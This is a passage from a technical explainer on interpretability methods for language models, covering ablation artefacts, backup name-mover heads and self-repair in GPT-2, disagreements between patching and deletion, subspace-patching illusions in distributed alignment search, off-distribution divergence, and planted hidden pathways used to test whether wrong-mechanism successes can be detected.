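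Disturbing the late layers made the models predict a space at 70 to 91% of all positions in the maths texts, whatever the right token was, so their accuracy on actual spaces rose from about 2% to between 79 and 95%. These accidentally correct predictions reduced the apparent damage from disturbing the late layers, which made the early layers look more important for maths. In the articles, the disturbed models mostly defaulted to other tokens, such as a comma or "and", and gained much less accuracy on spaces.

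Li and colleagues equalised the norm of the disturbance between the two kinds of text, but the artefact remained, with overall effects of +0.027, +0.040 and +0.040. The artefact came from what the disturbed models predicted by default, which a norm-matched control doesn't detect.

Another control shuffled the written reasoning in the maths solutions while keeping the same mix of tokens. No model showed a positive effect for content words, but none had with the reasoning intact either, so there was no effect for shuffling to remove. The control supports the view that ordinary words had no early-layer effect, but it can't show that such an effect depended on the reasoning.

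A smaller effect did appear for content words when the models predicted the very next token and the researchers blended in activations from other texts instead of averages. Differences in starting accuracy caused this effect. Qwen2.5-7B correctly predicted 88% of the content words in the maths texts and 39% in the articles. Suppose disturbing the early layers removes 93% of the correct predictions in both, and disturbing the late layers removes 90%. The gap between early and late damage is then 2.6 percentage points for the maths texts and 1.2 for the articles, even though the layers do the same thing in both.

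Li and colleagues corrected for this by separating the words each undisturbed model got right from those it got wrong, and giving the two groups the same weights in both kinds of text. Before the correction, the effect was between +0.009 and +0.015 across five models. Afterward, it was between −0.003 and +0.003, and every confidence interval included zero.

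## Backup heads: when removing a used component does little damage

Deleting a component may do little damage even when the model uses what it carries, because other components can make up for the loss. The best-known case is in the GPT-2 small circuit for indirect object identification, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out head by head in *Interpretability in the Wild*.

### Deleting the heads that copy the name

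In this task, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference is 3.56. The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. At the second "John", several heads detect that the name has occurred before. The S-inhibition heads use this signal to make the name movers, which copy a name to the output, attend less to "John".

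There is good evidence that the model uses its three name movers, two in layer 9 and one in layer 10. When they attend to a name, it is among their top five output tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues also replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those from a sentence in which the two people had swapped roles. The name movers then copied "John", and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16.

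Yet deleting all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%. The deletion replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This result alone would suggest that the name movers hardly matter.

After the deletion, Wang and colleagues found eight other heads that now pushed the output towards the right name, and called them backup name movers. Four of these behave much like ordinary name movers, and the other four vary in what they do. Two more heads normally lower the right name's score. After the deletion, one lowered it less and the other began to raise it.

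### Direct and total effects

To measure compensation, we need to separate two effects of replacing a component:

total effect = change in the logit when later layers can respond

direct effect = change in the logit when all other components keep their clean outputs

self-repair = total effect − direct effect

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a head that directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit. If deleting the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the logit instead falls by 0.9, self-repair is −0.4, which the paper calls downstream breakage because later components now work worse. The total effect on the logit is a net figure, so a small one could come from breakage and repair cancelling out.

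The direct effect doesn't include repair, but it can't replace the total effect as a measure of importance. It also leaves out everything a component does through later layers, which is nearly everything that components in early layers do.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared each layer's direct effect on the output with the effect of deleting it, using a language model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 factual prompts. They expected deletion to do at least as much damage as the direct effect suggested, since it might also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, it did less. When they replaced the output of a middle attention layer with its output on other prompts, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. They called this compensation the Hydra effect.

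Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. But McGrath and colleagues found backup behavior in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't required. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself sometimes breaks components, which would favor networks that can work without them.

Rushing and Nanda offer another explanation, in which many heads can do the same job and the first one to do it leaves a signal that it is done. Deleting that head also removes the signal, so a later head does the job. On this view, the backup heads respond to the missing signal rather than to damage as such. In support, Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, and the backup heads began to copy names.

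### Repair without a backup

Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair on ordinary text when they replaced single heads in several families of models. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

Part of it came from layer normalisation, the rescaling of the residual stream before a component reads it. Let S be the divisor in the final normalisation before the deletion and S′ the divisor afterwards. If no later component responds, the change in the right answer's logit is

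Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × direct effect

If a head's output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, deleting it makes the stream shorter, so S′ is smaller than S and all the remaining contributions grow. Suppose the logit is 10, the direct effect of the deletion is −0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so rescaling has offset 0.19 of the 0.5 without any component taking over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard the figure as rough. They advise against zero ablation because it affects the scale most.

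Repair can also come from a component that was counteracting the deleted one. Suppose P adds x to a logit, and a later component N reads P's output and subtracts 0.7x. Deleting P removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, which was P's net contribution in the intact model. No inactive component has become active. In McGrath and colleagues' model, this kind of repair became more important with depth. At layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the repair came from MLPs that now subtracted less.

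Such opposition is common in ordinary runs. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, especially in the first two-thirds of the network. The average cosine between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Deleting a layer in these models should therefore also remove part of the next layer's correction, which would look like repair. They didn't find the pattern in GPT-2, so it doesn't explain the backup name movers.

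Both kinds of repair can occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports the effects of removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one by one. Retrieval heads fetch words from earlier in the text. As more were removed, the backup heads contributed more, and the heads that normally suppress copied words suppressed them less. By the tenth removal, this suppression had almost stopped, so reducing it further could provide little additional repair.

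There may be other compensating components that nobody has found. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* points out that researchers found the known ones by removing a component and seeing what else changed. The usual measure of that change gets worse farther from the output, and the paper gives this as the reason all the known ones are in late layers.

### Which direction finds which arrangement

Redundancy also affects patching, as in the earlier example of a component that needs the right input from either A or B, or from both. Write 1 for the right output and 0 for a failure:

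| State of the two inputs | A OR B | A AND B |
|---|---|---|
| Both clean | 1 | 1 |
| One clean, one corrupted | 1 | 0 |
| Both corrupted | 0 | 0 |

Corrupting one input in a clean run moves us from the top row to the middle row, which changes the output only for AND. Restoring one input in a corrupted run moves us from the bottom row to the middle row, which changes the output only for OR. Both experiments end in the same state, and the only difference is whether we compare that state with the clean run or the corrupted run.

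Corruption therefore finds the inputs to an AND gate, while restoration finds the inputs to an OR gate. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves this for circuits made of such gates and adds a third kind of gate, which sums its inputs. Both methods find the inputs to a sum, because each input changes the output by its own share.

The name movers look more like an OR. In the experiment by Vaidyanathan and colleagues described earlier, restoring one of them had a far larger effect than corrupting it. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest treating backup heads as a lossy OR. If a head adds X and its backup replaces 0.7X when the head is deleted, there is still a net loss of 0.3X, which is often large enough to notice.

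A backup that stays inactive until it is needed, like the one in the discussion of optimal ablation, is harder to find than either input of an OR. Let A output a, which is +1 or −1 depending on the right answer. Let B output a when A's output is zero, and 0 otherwise. The margin is 2a times the sum of the two outputs.

| Intervention in the clean run | Margin |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| A set to zero | 2 |
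| B set to zero | 2 |
| Both set to zero | 0 |
| A replaced from a run with the other answer | −2 |

We can detect A's role by giving it the wrong answer, but no single intervention in either direction reveals B's role. Restoring B in a corrupted run has no effect because its clean activation is zero. We have to remove A first to see what B can do.

The backup, B, doesn't compensate for wrong content here because it is inactive whenever A outputs any answer. A backup that compensated for wrong answers as well as missing ones could hide A's role in this test too.

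### A patch that flips a decision no deletion flips

Deletion and patching can disagree even if no other component compensates. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* proves this for a model in which components add their contributions to a margin, whose sign decides the answer. Deleting a component subtracts its contribution in the receiving run from the margin, while patching it also adds its contribution from the donor run.

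Suppose the margin is the sum of contributions from two components, each contributing −0.5 on the receiving prompt and +1 on the donor prompt. The margin is then −1 in the receiving run and +2 in the donor run.

| Intervention in the receiving run | Change | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1 |
| Patch either component | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Delete either component | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Delete both | +1 | 0 |

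Patching either component flips the decision, but deleting just one of them does not. A researcher who only deleted components one at a time might conclude that neither matters, although together they carry the entire difference between the prompts. The reverse can also happen, as with the toy component P from earlier sections, which matters when we delete it but not when we patch it.

The proof assumes that deleting one component leaves the others' contributions unchanged, which isn't generally true in a transformer. Khemais therefore looked for the same disagreement in an ordinary pretrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, 2026). For each of five pairs of names, he searched 364 heads and MLPs for up to six whose clean activations together restored the right answer in a corrupted run. He then set the same components to zero in the clean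 run and compared the sizes of the two effects.

| Names | Recovery from patching | Difference between prompts left after deletion | Gap between patching and deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary/John | 1.000 | 0.245 | 0.678 |
| Alice/Bob | 0.963 | 0.224 | 0.489 |
| Sarah/Tom | 0.999 | 0.168 | 0.546 |
| Anna/Mike | 1.000 | 0.761 | 0.852 |
| Lucy/Sam | 0.673 | 0.396 | 0.224 |

The gap between the effects of patching and deletion was never small. In the Anna and Mike prompts, patching six components restored the answer completely, but deleting them left 76% of the difference between the two prompts.

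This is a weaker test of the theorem than it may seem, because the theorem concerns single components and Khemais patched and deleted whole groups. He had also chosen the groups because patching them worked, which favours patching in the comparison. The theorem doesn't predict how large the gap should be, and setting components to zero can disrupt the model as well as remove content. Khemais calls the overall result mixed. Still, it shows that patching and deletion can give very different results for the same components in a real model.

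### Deleting the backups as well

The obvious remedy is to delete a component together with its suspected backups. Wang and colleagues did this with their circuit on its own, replacing the rest of the model's heads with averages. Removing the three name movers one after another took the logit difference from 2.62 to 2.26, then to 1.91, and then back up to 2.11. Removing six backup heads as well brought it down to 0.81. (The paper's main text implies a starting value of about 3.10, so the size of the first drop is uncertain.)

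*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) turns this idea into a method for finding backups. It deletes each candidate B twice, once with the main components A present and once with them removed, and compares

(damage from deleting B without A) − (damage from deleting B with A)

In the toy example with the silent backup, the difference is 2 − 0 = 2. If B matters equally in both cases, the difference is zero, so a fixed amount of disruption cancels out. In eight models other than GPT-2, circuits completed with the backups found this way did better than those completed with the same number of random components.

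But removing more components also disturbs the model more, and the disturbances may not simply add up. Suppose two components each output 5 on every prompt. The margin stays at 2 if their total output falls by up to 5, and any further drop is subtracted from it. Deleting either component alone leaves the margin at 2, but deleting both lowers it to −3. The formula gives a difference of 5, which makes one component look like a strong backup for the other, although neither carries any information about the prompt. Replacing both with their mean outputs would reveal the mistake, because the margin would stay at 2.

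A larger deletion can change the kind of error a model makes. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse* includes experiments on small transformers that look up a value for a key. A marker tells the model whether the key is plain or coded, and the model must decode a coded key before looking it up. In one network, deleting a single head made the model decode plain keys by mistake in 93% of cases, while it still got 96.3% of the coded ones right. Deleting the MLP in the same layer as well produced the opposite error. The network then treated coded keys as plain in 97.7% of cases and got 99.7% of the plain ones right. From the joint deletion alone, we would have assigned the head the wrong role.

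A joint deletion should therefore be compared with deletions of other sets of components of the same size, preferably using replacement activations that keep whatever is constant across prompts. Patching the whole group from a run with a different answer is more informative, because it shows whether the output changes to that run's answer.

It is also hard to know whether the group is complete. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, which should have the same effect if the circuit contains everything relevant. Removing random sets of heads, or whole classes such as the name movers, produced only small gaps between the two. But when they searched for sets that produced a large gap, they found one where it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The circuit already included eight backup heads, but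 it still did not account for everything the model could fall back on.

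## Subspace patches that work through a pathway the model does not use

In most of the cases so far, the best evidence that the model uses what a component carries was that its answer changed to the one the donor's value predicts. Patching only part of an activation vector can produce this result even if the model doesn't normally use that part. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) found examples in GPT-2 with the popular method distributed alignment search (DAS).

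### How distributed alignment search works

A single layer can carry several kinds of information at once, and each may lie along a direction that combines many of the vector's entries. To patch along a direction v of length 1, researchers replace only the part of the vector that points along v:

h_patched = h + (v·h_donor − v·h) v

Here h is the activation in the receiving run. Everything at right angles to v stays as it was.

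Geiger and colleagues introduced DAS in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) as a way to search for such directions:

1. Write down a simple algorithm that the model might be following, such as "find the repeated name, then output the other one".
2. Take pairs of prompts, and use the algorithm to work out what the answer would be if one of its variables had the donor's value.
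3. Patch along v and measure the probability the model gives to that answer.
4. Adjust v by gradient descent to raise this probability, without changing the model's weights.
5. Test v on new pairs.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new pairs for which the model gives the predicted answer. The full method can also swap several dimensions at once, and a later version, Boundless DAS, learns how many to swap (*Interpretability at Scale*, 2023).

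With latent reasoning vectors, researchers chose the patch first and then checked for the predicted answer. DAS instead searches for the direction that most reliably produces that answer. Researchers still use it to locate concepts, and *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) describes it as a search for "a subspace that causally carries the target concept".

The original experiments already gave some reason for caution. In one, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that matched perfectly with whether one word entails another, but they could break it down into parts that represented which words were present.

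### The illusion in two dimensions

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is +1 for class A and −1 for class B, but nothing later in the model depends on it. The second is 0 on every natural input, and the model's output equals this coordinate.

Now patch from a class A state, (1, 0), into a class B state, (−1, 0), along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2. The projections onto v are 1/√2 and −1/√2, a difference of √2, so the patched state is

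(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

Patching along the diagonal from A into B moves the output from 0 to 1. Patching from B into A gives (0, −1) and moves the output to −1. A donor of the same class changes nothing, because its projection onto the diagonal is the same. The diagonal therefore passes the test with both same-value and other-value donors. Yet replacing the whole state (−1, 0) with (1, 0) leaves the output at 0, because the output doesn't depend on the class on natural inputs.

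The diagonal combines two directions. One varies with the class but has no effect on the output, and Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. The other, which they call dormant, can affect the output but never varies. Patching along either one alone does nothing. If the patched direction v makes an angle α with the disconnected direction, the patch moves the dormant coordinate in proportion to cos α × sin α. This is largest at 45 degrees, so a search for the strongest effect will tend towards an equal mix.

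Patching along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, gives (0, −1), the opposite effect, and the two cancel when we patch the whole state. More generally, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. They found that a standard form of DAS had a larger effect than the whole-state patch at most sites inside the network, and on almost all tasks just before the output. Training for a large effect also favours parts that the rest of the vector normally opposes, so a larger effect doesn't necessarily mean that researchers have isolated a concept more cleanly, though they often read it that way.

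### A direction in GPT-2's eighth MLP

In indirect object identification, the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers in later layers use that signal. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but earlier research found that it contributes little to the task.

This MLP computes 3,072 hidden numbers and multiplies them by a matrix to get the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream. The matrix must map at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions to zero, so the hidden numbers can vary with the order of the names in many directions without affecting the MLP's output.

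Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction on these hidden numbers and another on the residual stream after layer 8. The donor prompts had the same two names in the opposite order, so a successful patch should make the model choose the wrong name. The table gives the fall in the logit difference as a percentage of its clean value. A fall of more than 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average, and a negative figure means the patch strengthened its preference for the right one.

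| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part that the output matrix reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part that the output matrix ignores | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part that the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
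| Only the part that the name movers ignore | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Patching the whole MLP did not weaken the right answer, but patching one direction within it removed nearly half of the logit difference. Removing the part of that direction that the output matrix maps to zero eliminated most of the effect, even though this part does nothing by itself. The two-dimensional example shows the same pattern. By contrast, the direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect without the part that the name movers do not use.

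Overfitting doesn't explain the result, because the test prompts used new names, objects, places and sentence patterns. The effect also doesn't depend on anything the MLP had learned. It was even larger when Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. The effect apparently comes from the layer's position between heads that write a signal and heads that read it.

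Subspaces with more dimensions have the same problem. Patching a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP reduced the logit difference by 62%. Enlarging the subspace to contain both the ignored and the readable part of each direction lowered that reduction to 17%.

They found a similar pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. A direction in an MLP could change the answer for the Eiffel Tower from "Paris" to "Rome", even in layers where patching the whole MLP had almost no effect. They also connect this with ROME, the method that edits a fact by changing one layer's weights. For an MLP activation x, the edit and the patch add similar terms to the layer's output:

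edit: (b·x) a

patch: (v·x_donor − v·x) Wv

where W is the output matrix, and a and b are the two vectors that define the edit. Both measure the activation along one direction and write the result to the residual stream along another. In layers 20 to 35, a slightly more general subspace intervention closely reproduced ROME's edits, but it had almost no effect without the part that W ignores. This could explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits work even in layers where tracing doesn't locate the fact.

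Makelov and colleagues recommend several checks:

- Patch the whole component as well as the direction.
- Remove whatever the next matrix ignores and see whether the effect remains.
- Check which part of the direction varies on natural inputs.
- Prefer the residual stream, since everything earlier components contribute at that position has to pass through it.
- Find out which components write to the direction and which read from it.

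The residual-stream direction also passed the last check. Only the S-inhibition heads had outputs along this direction that depended on the order of the names. The direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Several developers of DAS responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They agree that such directions will be common in MLPs, but regard this as a fact about how networks represent information. Natural activations vary partly in ways the next layer ignores, so even a direction the model uses will often include some of that variation.

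They argue that the proposed test would reject a genuine direction. Their example is a small network from the original paper. The network turns an input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second entry plus the third. The output is therefore x, and the third entry seems to carry it. Patching along the diagonal (1, 1, 0) also works. With an input of 1 and a donor input of 5, the patched state is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5.

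Wu and colleagues then apply the test to the third entry, (0, 0, 1). The output weights are (0, 2, 1), and the part of the direction that lies along these weights is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, 20% of the full effect, so by this test the third entry is also an illusion.

This figure depends on not rescaling the vector. A normal patch uses a direction of length 1, and Makelov and colleagues rescaled to that length in their experiments. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to increase the loss, but here the rescaled patch gives 5, with no loss. The test still fails in this network because the part of (1, 1, 0) that the weights read becomes the same vector after rescaling, so it also gives 5. A network with a single output number has only one direction that its output weights can read, so the test can't distinguish the two candidates.

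Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that if we rotate the hidden coordinates of this network, the diagonal takes over the role of the third entry, and that neither description is mathematically preferable. For GPT-2, they assume that the boundaries between heads, MLPs and the residual stream are meaningful, arguing that heads and MLPs tend to do different jobs.

The other disagreement is about how strong the evidence is. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the answers, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. In their own experiments, they got about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They also object to using the logit difference, because it can halve without changing the answer, as when the right name's probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%.

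GPT-2's average logit difference on these prompts was about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1, so it was not that close to a tie. A fall of 46.7% reduces the odds to about 6 to 1, which is a large effect for one direction in one layer. But a researcher who insisted on a high interchange accuracy would have rejected this direction, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than that it would mislead a careful study.

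The objection to the factual recall experiment is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. DAS could therefore succeed with any direction that produced the donor's answer for that pair. Wu and colleagues expect that most of these directions would fail on other facts.

Neither side disputes that patching one direction can have an effect that patching the whole component doesn't have. Makelov and colleagues consider another explanation, in which the MLP contains two subspaces that both carry the signal and normally cancel out. Grant and colleagues give an example of this with a four-number state and the output

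y = h_1 − h_2 + ½h_3 + ½h_4

where h_1 and h_2 are always equal on natural inputs. The state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1, and the donor (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. If we patch only the second entry, the state becomes (1, 3, 1, 1) and the output is −1, exactly as in the donor run. On natural inputs, however, the sign of the output depends only on h_3 and h_4.

Both groups think such exact cancellation is unlikely in real models. Makelov and colleagues add that it would not easily explain their result with random weights, and that it would have to involve nearly every MLP between two communicating components. Even if cancellation occurs, it doesn't support the claim that the MLP transmits the order of the names in a normal run. The two sides later came closer to agreement, and Geiger, who had signed the reply, co-authored the 2024 conference version of the original paper.

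### Unnatural states that do no harm

The patched state (0, 1) is off-distribution, because the second coordinate is always 0 on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues call this divergence and study when it matters. Their disc example showed that mixing coordinates from two natural states can cause it. They found it in three common methods: adding the mean difference between two classes, rewriting activations with a sparse autoencoder, and Boundless DAS. They measured it by the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far one cloud of points must move to match another.

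Some divergence from natural activations does not affect the output. If Wd = 0 for a matrix W and a change d, then W(h + d) = Wh, and later layers receive the same input as before. Divergence can also be harmless when later layers use the altered value. Suppose the natural states are (1, 1) and (3, 3), and later layers use the exact value of the first entry but only the sign of the second. Patching the second entry can produce (3, 1), which never occurs naturally, but the output is the same as for (3, 3).

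### A decision flipped by a silent unit

Divergence is harmful, or "pernicious" in Grant and colleagues' terms, when it switches on a hidden pathway. They illustrate this with a small network that takes four numbers and has three units. Each unit uses a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h_2 − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h_1 + h_2 − h_3 − h_4)

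The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states. The class averages are (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for B, so the mean difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to a class B state should turn it into class A.

| State | Four numbers | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
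| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 plus mean difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 plus mean difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The prediction holds in both cases. For B2, the score comes from unit 1, which also detects A1, while for B1 it comes entirely from unit 3, which is zero on all four natural states. The change to B1 therefore works through a unit that plays no part in recognising class A, and someone looking only at the output would wrongly conclude that the mean difference captures how the network recognises that class.

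As a safeguard, Grant and colleagues suggest moving the altered state to the nearest point among the natural class A states and their weighted averages. In this example, unit 3 then becomes inactive and the score returns to zero, which they take as confirmation that divergence caused the flip. But the same step also removes the effect for B2, where an ordinary unit produced it. Both altered states move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of A1 and A2, which the network scores as zero. Losing the effect therefore doesn't prove that a hidden pathway caused it. Checking which units became active is more informative here.

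### Changes that appear only in another context

A hidden pathway can also have effects that the experiment doesn't reveal. Grant and colleagues extend the network to choose between three classes, with a number c that depends on the context:

score for A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3

score for B = 0.25

score for C = unit 3 + c − 1

A wins if it ties with B. After the change to B1, A and B both score 0.25, and C scores c − 0.5. The network outputs A if c is below 0.75, so the patch seems to work, but it outputs C if c is above 0.75. On the natural states, unit 3 is inactive and C scores c − 1, so C can't win unless c exceeds 1.25. When c is between 0.75 and 1.25, the patch therefore makes the network output C, which it would not do for any natural state of either class.

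An experiment run only at c = 0 would miss this effect, which Grant and colleagues call a dormant behavioural change. They recommend repeating interventions in different contexts and reporting any divergence that affects later layers, though nobody can test every context.

Whether a divergence is harmful also depends on the claim. Unit 3 does not undermine the narrow claim that adding the mean difference makes this network choose class A when c is low, but it seriously undermines the claim that the network normally recognises class A this way. Even a change that leaves a layer's total output the same can invalidate a claim about the individual weights inside it, since changes in the separate products may cancel out. Researchers may also move a state off-distribution on purpose, for example to confirm that later layers ignore a certain direction.

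### Training patches to stay close to natural states

Grant and colleagues tried to reduce divergence by adding a term to the training objective of DAS. Suppose a patch should produce a state in which one variable has the donor's value and the others keep their own. They average natural states that already have this combination of values and call the result h_CL, the counterfactual latent vector. The added loss is

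L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

where ĥ is the patched state. The total loss is the usual DAS loss plus ε × L_CL, where ε sets how much closeness counts.

They applied this to Boundless DAS in a 7-billion-parameter language model based on Llama. With a small ε, the patched states moved closer to natural ones, and interchange accuracy stayed about the same.

They also tested a version that used only the closeness term, applied separately to each subspace, on a small classifier with ten artificial classes. The earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 with the ordinary DAS loss to 0.007 with the new one, and accuracy went from 99.7% to 99.9%. When they trained the alignment on one group of classes and tested it on another, the new loss did better, and alignments with less divergence in training generally transferred better.

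That is a practical reason to reduce divergence, but it comes from a simple artificial task. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that staying close to natural states doesn't guarantee that a patch avoids hidden pathways, and they have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless divergence. The average used as a target may also cause problems. In the ReLU example, the target for class A would be (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network doesn't classify as A.

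### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS normally restricts itself to rotations of the activation space, which assumes that a variable occupies a set of straight directions. Some information in networks doesn't seem to be arranged this way, so researchers might want to allow curved maps as well. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that success then becomes almost meaningless. If the map can be any reversible function, a perfect match exists between any algorithm and any network that solves the task, under these further assumptions:

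- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs produce different states in every layer.
- Some state in each layer can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

If every input produces a distinct state, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the two inputs involved in a swap and select a state that makes the network output whatever the algorithm requires. The map then computes the algorithm's result, and the network only has to turn the selected state into an answer.

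Training often found such a map in practice, though the proof doesn't guarantee that it will. Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as maps and tested them on indirect object identification with Pythia language models. The maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. With Pythia-410M, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. In a small classifier with random weights, the most complex map exceeded 80% accuracy. But training failed to find a good map for one algorithm, which copies the first input, and accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map.

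The flexible map scored poorly on the test prompts when they had no names in common with the training prompts. A random split of prompts that share the same names is therefore too easy a test. Passing the harder test isn't enough to show that the model uses a pathway either, since Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction kept its effect with new names.

Rotations gave more sensible results. Their accuracy on Pythia-410M rose roughly as the model's own ability did, and came close to 100% only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues see this as an intuitive reason to favour straight directions, but say they can't justify it formally. Even the rotations sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, which suggests the rotations had learned part of the task themselves.

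## Planted pathways: testing whether wrong-mechanism successes can be detected

Grant and colleagues had no method for telling harmful divergence from harmless, and such a method would be hard to check. In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful patches worked through the model's normal mechanism, so there are no right answers to compare the method's results with. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created cases with known answers by adding hidden pathways to pretrained models. They could then switch a pathway off and see which interventions had depended on it.

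### A pathway that the benchmark prompts never switch on

The experiments cover GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In one task, the model must continue "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". In the other, it must continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he" rather than "she". The prompts come in pairs that differ only in number or gender. An intervention changes the residual stream at one layer and position. It succeeds if the model then prefers the donor prompt's answer.

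Liu and Chen planted each pathway two or four layers after the patched layer. It has 24 units, and each unit computes

a = ReLU(u·x − b)

where x is the normalised input to the MLP in that later layer at the last token, and u is a fixed direction. The threshold b is the largest value that u·x reaches on any benchmark prompt, plus 0.05 to 0.8 standard deviations. Every unit therefore outputs exactly zero on all the benchmark prompts, and the model answers them as before. If an intervention pushes u·x above b, the unit switches on. In most versions, each standard deviation above the threshold changes the logit difference by about 3.

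Half of the units respond to directions in which x varies a lot, so an intervention can trigger them by exaggerating a natural change. The rest respond to directions in which x hardly varies, so only an unnatural state can trigger them. In each group, half of the units push the output towards one of the two answers, and the other half push it in a random direction.

The pathways come in four families, which differ in where the output goes:

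| Family | Where the output goes | What is unnatural when it switches on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | New units that write directly to the output | Units that are otherwise always zero become active |
| Hijack | One existing neuron with a strong effect on the answer | That neuron leaves its usual range |
| Distributed | 64 existing neurons | Some of these neurons leave their usual ranges |
| In-range | 128 existing neurons, each held within its usual range | Only the combination of values |

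A researcher could notice silent, hijack and distributed pathways by looking at one unit at a time, but could not notice an in-range pathway this way.

### Labelling each intervention

Liu and Chen run each intervention twice, once with the pathway on and once with it off. They label the intervention a wrong-mechanism success if it produces the donor's answer only when the pathway is on. They call a decision pathway-dominated if more than half of its margin comes from the pathway.

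The two labels can differ. Suppose the margin in favour of the donor's answer starts at −4, and a change of length s adds 2s to it through the model's own mechanism. Once s exceeds 1, a planted pathway adds another 3(s − 1).

| Length of change | Margin with pathway off | Margin with pathway on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | −1.6 | −1.0 | Failure |
| 1.5 | −1.0 | +0.5 | Wrong-mechanism success |
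| 3 | +2.0 | +8.0 | Success that doesn't need the pathway |

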